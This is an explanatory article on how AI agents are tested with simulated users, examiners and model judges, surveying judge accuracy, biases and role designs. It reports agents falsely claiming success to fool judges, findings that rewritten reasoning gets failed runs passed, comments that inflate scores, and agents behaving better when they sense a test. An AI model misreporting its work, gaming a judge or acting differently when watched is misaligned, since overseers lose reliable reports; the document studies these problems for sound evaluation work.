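All of these errors had got past the first check. Lee and colleagues found that correcting one mistake often led the simulated user to make another, because it couldn't follow all its rules at once. The simulated user and the final reviewer together cost less than a cent per task. But a checker can also remove realistic behaviour, since real people leave early and change their minds.

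Voiding runs can bias the score too. Lee and colleagues rightly rerun a conversation whether or not the agent succeeded. If they voided only failures, agents would get extra attempts but never lose an undeserved pass. The tester also has to establish who was at fault. Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench's current software retried runs that ended in an empty or malformed reply. If the problem persisted, it left those runs out of the score, even when the agent had caused the problem. Under that rule, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, but it scored 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted the agent's own errors as failures.

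Assigning blame takes fairly detailed rules. In *RealCLI* (2026), a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, the simulated user is at fault if it approves a mistake and the agent then acts on the approval, but not if the agent never gave it a chance to speak. In *Memphis* (2026), which simulates a whole delivery task, an auditor reads each run and rates it as fair, mostly fair, partly fair or not fair, according to how likely it is that an error outside the agent's control changed the result. The developers kept revising the simulation until, among other conditions, ten runs in a row contained no such error that had probably changed the result.

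## How the judge decides, and how far its verdicts can be trusted

Even when the examiner makes no errors, the judge can reach a wrong verdict. Whoever sets up the judge chooses what it sees, what it compares the result with, and what kind of verdict it returns, and each choice can change the outcome of the same run.

### One run, several verdicts

Suppose a user asks an agent for the total of a company's unpaid invoices and tells it not to change the ledger. The ledger contains duplicate entries. The agent deletes them from the ledger, adds up the rest and replies, "The unpaid invoices come to $8,420." The total is right, but the agent changed the ledger to get it, which the user had forbidden. The table gives three points for the right total and two for leaving the ledger unchanged.

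| What the judge sees | What it compares with | What it returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | The correct total | Yes or no | Yes |
| Final message and tool log | The correct total | Yes or no | Yes |
| Final message | Both requirements | Yes or no | A guess, since nothing in the message concerns the ledger |
| Final message and tool log | Both requirements | Yes or no | No |
| Final message and tool log | Both requirements | Points | 3 out of 5 |
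| Final message and tool log | "Accurate and helpful" | A rating from 1 to 5 | Depends on how serious the judge considers the deletion |
| The same for two agents | "Accurate and helpful" | A preference | Depends on what the other agent did |

The tool log would show the deletion, but the conversation alone would not. Comparing copies of the ledger from before and after the run would also show it, unless the agent restored the rows before finishing. A preference between two agents is the least informative verdict here, because the better one may still have failed.

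*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes three common formats for model judges: a score for one output, a choice between two outputs, and a checklist. TaskWeaver's scoring points form a weighted checklist.

Even with the full record, judges can be bad at spotting forbidden steps. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,302 runs by web agents separately for success and side effects. Buying several irrelevant products along with the one the user wanted is a side effect, whether or not the agent succeeded. A judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged many runs for side effects, but the experts had found them in at most 7.2% of those runs. To check the ledger, a program that compares its two copies would be far more reliable.

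### Judging with and without a known answer

When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare short answers with stored ones in ExCyTIn-Bench, reviewers agreed with all 163 evaluations they checked. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o as a judge, but gave it only the task and the agent's final output. On 42 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning questions, its verdicts matched the human ones 57.14% of the time. The agent had answered half of the questions correctly, and coin tosses would have matched the human verdicts about 50% of the time.

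The questions in the two tests differ, so the stored answers may not explain the whole gap. But without a stored answer, the judge has to redo much of the agent's work. For example, one GAIA question asks for the city where certain Vietnamese specimens described in a 2010 paper ended up. The judge has to find the paper or rely on how plausible the agent's reply looks.

A longer conversation involves more decisions, and any of them can be wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, has runs of hundreds of steps, and the right next step depends on the earlier ones. If a judge is right about each requirement 96.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every requirement right in only about half of the runs that have 20 requirements.

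Gholami and colleagues compared their model judge with people on both kinds of question. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a judge and a person each pass 80% of runs. They would agree on 68% of runs by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.69. Gholami and colleagues' judge reached 0.68 on whether the agent had completed the task, and 0.53 on five aspects of the quality of the dialogue. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the second was calculated with partial credit for near misses, but this makes the lower agreement on quality more striking.

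### Judges that look for evidence

A judge can also collect evidence for itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed using one agent to judge another and tested the idea on DevAI, a set of 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements. One task is to produce images with a hidden word in them, and its requirements include a particular resolution and folder. Three coding agents based on GPT-4o attempted every task. Three experts independently judged every requirement, then debated their differences until they reached a consensus. The whole process took the experts 86.5 hours of work.

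The judging agent first maps the project's files and how they depend on each other. For each requirement, it finds and reads the relevant files, then decides whether the coding agent met it. The table shows how often different judges agreed with the experts' consensus. The last row follows from the share of requirements that each coding agent met. Neither model judge in the table had the record of the coding agent's steps.

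| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Judging agent | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Single expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Always answering no | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

The plain judge scored 84.2% for MetaGPT, but a judge that rejected everything would have scored 77.9%, because MetaGPT failed most requirements. For OpenHands, the plain judge did barely better than one that rejected everything. The judging agent did about as well as a single expert. That comparison slightly favours the experts, because they helped to form the consensus, but the researchers chose the judging agent's components partly by how well they worked on these tasks, which favours the agent.

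Zhuge and colleagues added the components one at a time to see which helped in judging OpenHands. A judge that could only answer questions about the requirement agreed with the consensus 65.0% of the time. Adding a map of the files raised agreement to 76.0%, adding the ability to read them raised it to 82.2%, and adding a way to locate the relevant ones raised it to 90.4%. A memory of its earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake could lead to others. The judging agent cost $30.58 for the whole set, about a dollar more than the plain judge, but it took two hours instead of 11 minutes.

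Yu's review is much more flattering, reporting that the judging agent differed from the experts only 0.3% of the time and the plain judge 31%. Those figures compare overall pass rates. The judging agent disagreed with the experts on 9.6% of OpenHands's individual requirements, but its wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out, so it passed 42.62% of the requirements and the experts passed 42.89%.

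Bhonsle and colleagues built a judging agent meant to work on any task without a list of requirements. It writes its own checklist of yes-or-no questions, searches the evaluated agent's log for evidence on each, checks the evidence and combines the results into one verdict. Agreement with the human verdicts was 61.90% on GAIA, up from 57.14% for the plain judge, and 73.68% on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, up from 63.16%.

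Those gains are weak evidence that the longer procedure helps. They amount to two more correct verdicts out of 42 and four more out of 38. The agent had passed 28 of the 38 programming tasks, so a judge that always answered yes would also have scored 73.68%. The paper also reports that the judge recognised 33.33% of the failed programming tasks, which is impossible with ten failures.

The mistakes that Bhonsle and colleagues describe are more useful. When a puzzle began by telling the agent that it was Van Helsing, the vampire hunter, the judge's checklist included whether the agent had travelled to the village. Sometimes the judge took a step in the agent's plan as evidence that the agent had carried it out. In the question about specimens, the user wanted the city's name without abbreviations, and the judge rejected "St. Petersburg" because "St." is short for "Saint". That reading of the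 instruction is defensible, but the answer would have been enough for a user who only wanted to know the city.

### Rules and model judges against expert labels

Lù and colleagues used their expert labels to compare 12 model judges with the benchmarks' own scoring rules. Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that were passed. The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the successful runs. A judge based on GPT-4o had a higher recall, 83.1%, but a precision of only 69.8%. No model judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs that each one passed were failures.

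The table shows the effect on agents' WebArena scores by comparing each agent's success rate according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge and the rules.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge is too generous to every agent and the rules are too strict, but the size of the error varies between agents. Both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts place it nine points below. The experts' labels are also fallible: when a second expert labelled one agent's WebArena runs, the two agreed in 89.3% of them on whether the agent had succeeded.

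These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and more recent checks give better results. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge agreed with human judgments on about 96% of 941 decisions about whether agents had followed written procedures. Two runs of the same judge disagreed almost as often (3.3%) as either did with the human judgments (3.4% and 3.6%). In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that have to respect a user's preferences, agreement was 95.7% on individual criteria and 95.2% on whether the agent had asked for each piece of information it needed. The second figure suggests that a judge can score clarifying questions well if it has a list of what the agent needed to ask. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested three judges on 126 runs by agents that operate graphical programs. The judges agreed with human labels 88–92% of the time and did worst when the evidence was visual, such as an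 icon or the layout of a page.

Newer models are probably part of the reason. But these benchmarks also divide the judge's work into specific questions, while Lù and colleagues' judges had to decide whether a whole run had succeeded. Each benchmark's developers checked the judge on their own tasks, so a tester who uses the same model on a different kind of task can't assume the same agreement.

### Finding one flaw in a conversation

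Agreement on pass or fail doesn't show whether the judge noticed what went wrong. To test this, *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5.5 write two conversations based on the same documents and put a single flaw in one turn of one of them. The flaw might be a contradiction, a forgotten instruction, or a confident answer where an ambiguous question called for clarification. The judge must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn in the other, and which of seven kinds of flaw it contains. A reply counts only if all three are correct. If the judge only had to pick the better conversation, it could be right half the time by guessing.

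Of 1,200 pairs, 652 remained after automatic checks and later filtering. The researchers also read 120 pairs by hand and dropped 17 because the planted flaw was ambiguous or was not the only flaw, so even planted answers need checking.

They rated 21 models with the Elo system used in chess, treating each pair of conversations as an opponent. If the judge's rating is R and the pair's rating is Q, the estimated chance of a correct reply is

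1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

The choice of model matters a lot for this kind of judging. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rating of 1,959, and the worst, gpt-oss-20b, had 762. On a pair rated midway between them, the formula gives the best judge a 97% chance of being right and the worst a 3% chance. Better instructions may not make up for a poor choice of model. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in four ways, and none made it judge as well as the older Opus 4.6.

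Weak judges classed far too many flaws as evasion, and named a missing clarifying question about 15 percentage points less often than it occurred. Since the seven kinds of flaw occurred in roughly equal numbers, the weakest judges hardly ever named that flaw.

### Known biases

A judge can also make errors that consistently favour certain answers. Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular place, such as the first of two. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measures it by taking a good answer, damaging a copy and showing the judge the pair in both orders. The bias is how often the good answer wins when shown first minus how often it wins when shown second. Order can change many verdicts even when this figure is near zero, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In a small English test with a 7-billion-parameter judge, most of the changes cancelled out and the bias was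 only 7 points, but the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for just 63% of pairs.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers. KC tests for it by padding the damaged copy with repeated sentences, so that the longer answer is certainly worse. Both biases matter more when the judge ranks agents or rates their reports than when it checks a single result against a stored answer. In that check, the judge doesn't choose between answers, and extra sentences shouldn't affect whether the result matches.

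Preference for a model's own answers is harder to remove. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors. The same eight then ranked all the answers to each question without being told who had written them. For each answer, let r be the rank from the model that wrote it and r̄ the average rank from the other seven. The bias is

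D = r̄ − r

A positive value means the model ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other models did. Because both ranks concern the same answer, a model can't get a high value just by writing good answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places, so hiding names does not solve the problem.

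No doctors ranked the answers in this comparison, so it can't show which judges were right. Some of the bias may also come from errors the agent and the judge share. A model that has learned a wrong dosage will give it in its answer and then miss the error when judging. Either way, an agent's score is too high if the judge is the same model.

Something similar happened in *RankJudge* when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a better explanation may be that models are good at recognising the kinds of flaws they would plant themselves.

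The size of a judge's bias towards models from its own family depends on the task. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards these models, after controlling for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ones and found no such bias in any of three model families. A stored answer leaves a judge less room for favouritism but probably doesn't eliminate it. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier research in which favouritism persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

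### What the agent writes about itself

The judge uses an agent's messages as evidence, but the agent may also be using them to argue that it succeeded. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a shop's website. It opened the second product in the first row instead and wrote that this was the right one. The judge couldn't see the page and accepted the claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the statement and passed the run.

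Neither agent was necessarily trying to deceive anyone. An agent that misreads a page will describe it wrongly, and a judge has less reason to doubt the description if it is sincere and fluent. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's stated reasoning, while keeping its actions the same, led judges to pass many more failed runs.

The best protection is to base the verdict on records that the agent did not write. A tool log, for example, shows whether the website accepted the filter. When the judge needs the agent's messages, the tester can instruct it to quote a tool result or a file for every requirement it marks as met. The tester can also leave out the agent's private reasoning, since a user would not normally see it. These measures aren't always enough. In another of Lù and colleagues' examples, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal, and the agent stopped after adding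 it to the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal, although the agent had only claimed to have found it.

### Checking the judge

The most direct check is to have people grade a sample of the same runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts independently graded 100 runs from five agent configurations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the same instructions, criteria and records as the judge. This is the right design for testing whether the judge handles its evidence well, but it can't show that the evidence was insufficient. If the judge passes a run after seeing only the agent's final message about the invoices, experts who see only that message will pass it too. For some runs, the human graders should therefore see more evidence than the judge does.

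The sample should include enough passes and enough failures, because a judge can be good at recognising one and bad at the other. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, the judge's mistakes were all wrong passes on single-app tasks and all wrong failures on multi-app tasks. An overall error rate would hide this difference. Testers can use the separate rates of wrong passes and wrong failures to correct the agent's score.

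A tester can check the judge without human labels by damaging a run known to be correct and seeing whether the judge detects the damage. KC suggests changing a value in a tool call, removing a step, altering a tool's result, or cutting the run off halfway. This shows what the judge misses, though real failures may be subtler than planted ones.

A second judge from another model family helps detect favouritism. *iOSWorld* compared two judges on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, and the Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than the judge from the agent's own family did. It also had five other models rescore 128 runs by a Claude agent. Most pairs of judges agreed fairly closely, but GPT-5.4 agreed less closely with the others, a difference that testing with a single judge would not have revealed.

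Several judges can also vote. If each of three judges is wrong with probability e and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³

With e at 15%, that is about 6%. The experts in the DevAI study came close to this when judging GPT-Pilot's work. Individually, they disagreed with the consensus on an average of 15.1% of requirements, while their majority vote disagreed on 6.0%. Model judges may gain less, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. If all three have learned the same wrong dosage, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* warns in its subtitle that consensus between models is not the same as alignment with people.

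### Keeping the judge out of the conversation

In TaskWeaver's protocol, the judge takes no part in the conversation. One advantage is that the tester gets a second reading of the task description. An examiner that misreads the description may give the agent a wrong fact, and if it also judges the result, it will probably repeat the mistake. A separate judge works better if it is a different model, since two copies of one model may misread the same sentence.

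A separate judge can also be wrong without ruining the test, because the tester can correct its instructions or replace it with a better model and judge the saved transcripts again. The conversations stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the judge. If the judge had taken part in the conversations, the tester would have to hold new ones, in which the agent and the examiner might both behave differently. *iPrefBench* judged every run in its main comparison a second time, using Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the results were consistent.

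But a judge that works only from the material supplied cannot ask for missing evidence. Suppose an agent writes that it has "handled the duplicates" in a ledger. If the tool log is incomplete, the judge can't tell whether the agent deleted them or merely left them out of the total, whereas someone in the conversation could have asked. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central weakness of such judges. The missing evidence may be the state of a file, the result of running a program, or a fact that the judge doesn't know.

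Much of the evidence is available without talking to the agent. The judging agent on DevAI opened files after the work was finished, and a judge can also run saved code or query a copy of the final database. The tester has to save this evidence because a website, for example, may change before anyone judges the run. When the available evidence is insufficient, the judge needs a third verdict besides yes and no that says so and leaves the case to a person. Alternatively, the judge can question the agent during the test, which changes the roles of both.

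Gathering evidence can cause problems of its own. You et al. list delays, badly chosen searches, misread tool results and the danger that a web page or file contains instructions that mislead the judge. A judge with permission to change files could also damage the evidence, so it should work on a copy.

The measured benefits of checking are uneven. You et al. compared five judges that carry out checks with three that only reason about the material they are given. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the best checking judge scored 83.7% and the best of the others 73.9%. But the other four checking judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three that only reason. On JudgeBench, a similar test with objectively correct answers, the best scores were almost equal, at 66.7% and 67.7%. The judges use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the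 effect of checking. Both tests also give the judge two finished responses, which leaves little evidence to look for. Judging an agent is more like DevAI, where the evidence is spread over a project's files and the ability to find and read the right ones made a large difference.

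## Who should know the answer: other ways to divide the roles

In TaskWeaver's protocol, the examiner knows the facts that an agent may ask for but may not give hints, and the judge has the ground truth. Other tests divide this knowledge differently, sometimes because the task wouldn't work otherwise.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests medical diagnosis with an examiner that knows the right answer but must not reveal it. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues), the examiner can see the solution and give hints. In *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), an examiner puts agents under pressure in situations with no stored answer. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the judge itself talks to the agent.

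The table describes the party that talks to the agent in each test. That party always knows the task.

| Test | Source of the task | Hidden facts | Ground truth | Hints | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver's protocol | Written in advance | Knows them | Doesn't need it | Forbidden | A separate judge |
| Medical diagnosis | A published case | Knows them and invents missing ones | Knows it | Forbidden | A separate judge |
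| Programming with an interviewer | An existing benchmark | Knows them | Knows it | Gives them | A separate judge |
| Pressure test | A plan and a library of traps | Sets the traps | None stored | Tries to mislead the agent | Several separate judges |
| Social simulation | A written criterion | Can look them up | None stored | Forbidden | Usually the same model |

### An examiner who knows the diagnosis

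Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the SDBench benchmark from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a man in Argentina who has a fever and is struggling to breathe. It can then ask questions, order tests, or give a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the gatekeeper answers the agent. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but releases a finding only when the agent asks for it. It refuses vague requests, so the agent has to order a particular blood test, not just "blood work". It must not interpret results. If a finding occurs in only one disease, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the agent orders the exact test that would show it.

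In early trials, physicians and models often ordered tests that weren't in the published case. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", which was a clue, because a patient whose own doctors never tested for a disease probably had a different one. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

Having to invent missing details is a good reason to give an examiner the ground truth. A gatekeeper that didn't know the patient had a heart infection might invent a normal heart scan and steer the agent away from the right diagnosis. TaskWeaver's examiner should not invent facts, because it can't tell which ones fit the stored answer. Knowing the answer helps only when it limits what the missing detail could be, as a diagnosis limits what a test would have shown. It wouldn't help an examiner invent a customer's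 favourite colour.

An examiner that knows the answer can also leak it. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and decided after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis. With a sample of this size, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.6% of replies. Physicians who took the test made about 14 requests per case, so if each request got its own reply, up to 8% of cases could contain a leak. The paper lists only mistakes that reveal too much, so the review may not have caught misleading invented results.

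The judge, OpenAI's o3 model, compares the agent's diagnosis with the published one and can consult the whole case file. It gives a score from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. A diagnosis gets 4 if it names the right disease but omits or slightly misstates a detail that would hardly change the treatment, so "bacterial endocarditis" can pass even if the published diagnosis also names the bacterium. A diagnosis gets 3 if it is wrong about something that would change the patient's tests or outlook, such as the cause or the part of the body affected.

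An answer that gives the right diagnosis alongside an unrelated one also scores only 3. An agent therefore can't pass by listing as many diseases as possible, as it could if a keyword search graded the answers.

Physicians at Microsoft graded 112 of the same diagnoses, half from an AI system and half from people. They disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict. The judge and the AI system both ran on o3. There was no sign that the judge favoured the system as a result, though the sample is too small to rule out a slight preference.

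SDBench also puts a price on information. All the questions an agent asks before its next test count as one $300 doctor's visit, and each test has a price from an American health system's published list. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The o3 model on its own suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. A system that first asked about hand sanitiser reached the right diagnosis for $795.

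Charging for information discourages an agent from ordering everything, which a live test with free answers would encourage. Nori and colleagues report cost and accuracy separately, so readers can decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth. But extra questions within a visit are free, so charging doesn't discourage an agent from asking fifty in a row.

### Physicians and models with the same examiner

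MAI-DxO, the system that asked about the hand sanitiser, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the costs. To compare it with people, Nori and colleagues had 21 physicians from the US and Britain take the agent's place and type questions to the same gatekeeper. The physicians diagnosed 19.9% of the 56 most recent cases correctly, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. They were not allowed to look anything up, because the published cases are online.

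In October 2026, Microsoft announced newer results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and the study appeared in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the difficult cases, while physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

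The examiner's role did not change. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes a separate model that holds the full case, answers only what it is asked, and simulates some of the missing results. It also gives estimated costs for the difficult cases.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
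| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |

Even without the panel, GPT-5 was far more accurate than the physicians. Adding the MAI-DxO panel raised its accuracy by 4.3 points and cut the cost by about a third. A test that supplied the whole case at the start could have measured accuracy, but not the difference in cost, because the agent would have had nothing to order.

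The physicians were mostly generalists working alone, who would normally refer patients like these to a specialist. EconoTimes notes that the comparison did not include specialist teams and does not show how patients would fare. The journal's cases also include no healthy patients, as Nori and colleagues point out, so an agent that always suspects a serious disease never raises a false alarm. The emergency cases better reflect everyday work, and the gap on them is smaller but still large.

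### An interviewer who gives hints

Under a no-hint rule, one early mistake can hide everything else an agent can do. Rontogiannis and colleagues tackled this problem using DevAI, a set of 55 AI development tasks that Zhuge and colleagues had used to test judging agents. One task is to build a program that recognises the mood of tweets. The agent must load a dataset, clean it, convert the words to numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy.

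Each of these steps depends on the ones before it. Let gⱼ be 1 if the agent met requirement j and 0 if not, and let dⱼ be 1 if it also met every requirement that j depends on. With m requirements, the score is

S = (g₁d₁ + … + gₘdₘ) / m

An agent that can't load the tweets scores 0 out of 5, whether or not it could have done the later steps. A hint that gets it past the first step would show whether it can do the rest.

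Rontogiannis and colleagues therefore wrote a reference solution for each task and gave it to a model they call the interviewer. The agent submits its program, and the harness runs it. The interviewer uses the output, the errors and the reference solution to write hints about what to fix. The agent submits a new version, and this continues until the interviewer considers every requirement met or the rounds run out. A separate judge scores the programs. The table shows the average share of requirements met, with GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer.

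| Agent's model | Before hints | After hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 6.6% | −28.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8% | 54.0% | +7.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0% | 45.6% | −9.5 |
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 56.7% | +0.9 |
| o4-mini | 50.6% | 58.9% | +8.3 |

The hints moved o4-mini from third place to first and GPT-4.1-mini from second to fourth. All five models are old. The changes of seven to ten points are only about twice their standard error if the before and after scores are treated as independent, but the large drop for GPT-3.5 is clear. The agent had to rewrite its whole program after each hint, and GPT-3.5 often failed to produce a complete one. A test that stops at the first solution would miss this failure, which is a real problem for users who ask for a correction and get back an incomplete program.

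Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests severely underestimate what models can do, but their figures suggest a smaller underestimate. Even o4-mini, the model that gained most, recovered only about a sixth of what it had missed, although the interviewer could see the solution.

The score after hints also depends on the interviewer. Experts rated 100 of GPT-4.1-mini's hints at 4.32 out of 5 on average. When GPT-4o-mini gave the hints instead, most agents gained very little. A low score after hints may therefore mean that the agent can't use advice, or that the advice was poor.

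Some hints also give away part of the solution. In one example, the agent had failed to load a set of Amazon reviews. The interviewer told it which file to change, which function to call, and the exact names of the dataset and the subset, all from the reference solution, so the agent only had to copy them. Every model improved most on problems with datasets and software environments, where such details matter. A user should arguably supply the dataset's name anyway, and in that case the original test was unfair, but the function's name is part of the solution.

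The same hint included a request for the agent to add code comments that referred to the requirement. This could raise the score without improving the program, because the judge finds the part of the code that most resembles the wording of each requirement, then decides whether that part meets it. A comment that repeats the requirement makes the right part easier to find and may make it look more finished than it is.

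The judge's errors also limit the scores. The judge marked even the reference solutions as meeting only 92.6% of the requirements, partly because some datasets are no longer available and partly because it rejected correct work.

Hints distort the results least when the tester scores the agent's first solution before giving any. That score is the same as in a test without hints, and a second score, taken after the hints, measures what the agent did with help. Reporting only the second score would give an agent that solved the task alone the same result as one that copied the answer. The number of hints also matters because an agent that needs one correction is more useful than one that needs six.

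### Situations with no stored answer

Sometimes the tester wants to know how an agent behaves when a user lies to it, flatters it or asks for something forbidden. There may be no single right reply to store, so the examiner creates the situation and the judge decides from written criteria whether the agent behaved well.

ProofAgent Harness, from Bousetouane's company of the same name, is software for tests of this kind. A human expert first sets the goals and scoring rules. The software selects traps, such as a false claim of authority or a fake company policy, from a library, and a model called the conductor works them into a conversation with the agent. Afterwards, several models with different points of view read the whole record and score it, citing particular turns as evidence. If they disagree, they vote again.

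Bousetouane reports that when strong agents failed, they usually did so only on particular criteria or at particular turns. A small model running on a local computer could also usefully challenge agents that used much larger models, although in subtle cases its results needed checking against a stronger tester. An examiner for this kind of test therefore doesn't always need to be as capable as the agent.

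Judges often do poorly without a stored answer, as the experiments on GAIA suggested, because they have to redo the agent's research. Their work is easier when the examiner sets a trap. If the examiner invents a policy that lets staff read out customers' addresses, for example, the judge only has to check whether the agent gave out an address. But the judge needs a list of what the examiner made up, because otherwise it may also treat the fake policy as real.

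Anthropic's Petri, a tool for auditing language models, divides the roles similarly. An auditor creates the situation and talks to the model under test (the "target"), and a judge scores the transcript.

Invented situations can fail if the agent realises that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would with a real customer. Separating the examiner from the judge would not help, because the fault is in the conversation itself. The examiner has to be plausible, so it should avoid exam-like questions and not contradict what it invented earlier. The judge can also note any message in which the agent mentions a test, but the absence of such messages doesn't prove that the agent was fooled, since it can notice the test without mentioning it.

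### A judge who joins in

If nobody insults an agent during a test, a judge who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell how the agent handles insults. Ryu and colleagues, at the games company Krafton, had this problem when evaluating characters in a life-simulation game. They let the judge play a member of a simulated family and create the situations it needed to evaluate.

They had 32 criteria, each describing one kind of behaviour. One is that a character asked to fetch a coffee either really fetches it or gives a reason for refusing. For each criterion, the judge looks up the characters' relationships and recent conversations, plans a situation, and starts it by talking or acting as any other character would. It then watches what the agent says and does. It can pass the agent, fail it, or rule that the evidence is insufficient.

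Ryu and colleagues compared this online judge with two judges that worked from records of ordinary sessions. One read the record once, and the other could search it and reread events. All three used GPT-5.4 mini and the same verdict definitions. In the table, coverage is how often the judge returned a pass or a fail, and agreement is how often it matched human labels.

| Judge | Coverage | Agreement | Passes identified | Failures identified |
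|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the record | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Takes part | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

The difference was greatest for conflicts, such as lies and broken promises. These rarely occur by themselves, so the judges with records could reach a verdict only about a fifth of the time. The online judge always reached one and agreed with people in 96% of cases.

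The agreement figures understate how well the other two judges performed, because a verdict of insufficient evidence counted as a mismatch whenever people had labelled the case a pass or a failure, even if the record contained nothing relevant. Across 288 evaluations, the judge that searched the record returned a pass or a fail in about 155 and matched the human label in 104 of them. The online judge returned a pass or a fail in about 265 and matched the label in 180. Both match rates are roughly two thirds. Taking part let the judge decide many more cases, but its individual verdicts seem to have been no more reliable.

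They were also too generous. The online judge missed 40% of the failures that people found. All the judges were weak at assessing memory, where the evidence may be a remark from much earlier in the game.

A judge that takes part in the conversation can accidentally give away the answer. Suppose a criterion asks how a parent reacts when a child reaches for a kitchen knife. If the judge, playing another relative, says that knives are dangerous, it has already supplied the reaction being tested. Ryu and colleagues therefore use a separate model call to check each planned message before the agent sees it. The check rejects messages that contain the desired behaviour, as well as those that ask what the agent would do in a hypothetical situation that the judge could create instead. The judge may say that the child is reaching for the knife, but must then wait for the agent to react.

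Ryu and colleagues do not recommend this method when a test has a clear measure of success, such as a score or a completion time. For an agent that issues refunds, checking the database is simpler and more reliable than having a judge play a customer.

### What separate roles prevent, and what they cost

An examiner can't leak an answer it doesn't have. Withholding the answer is safer than telling the examiner not to reveal it, because it doesn't rely on the model following instructions, and simulated users often disclose too much. SDBench gave its gatekeeper the answer so that it could invent test results, then had physicians check for leaks. That was reasonable, but there is no reason to give an examiner the answer if it never needs to invent anything.

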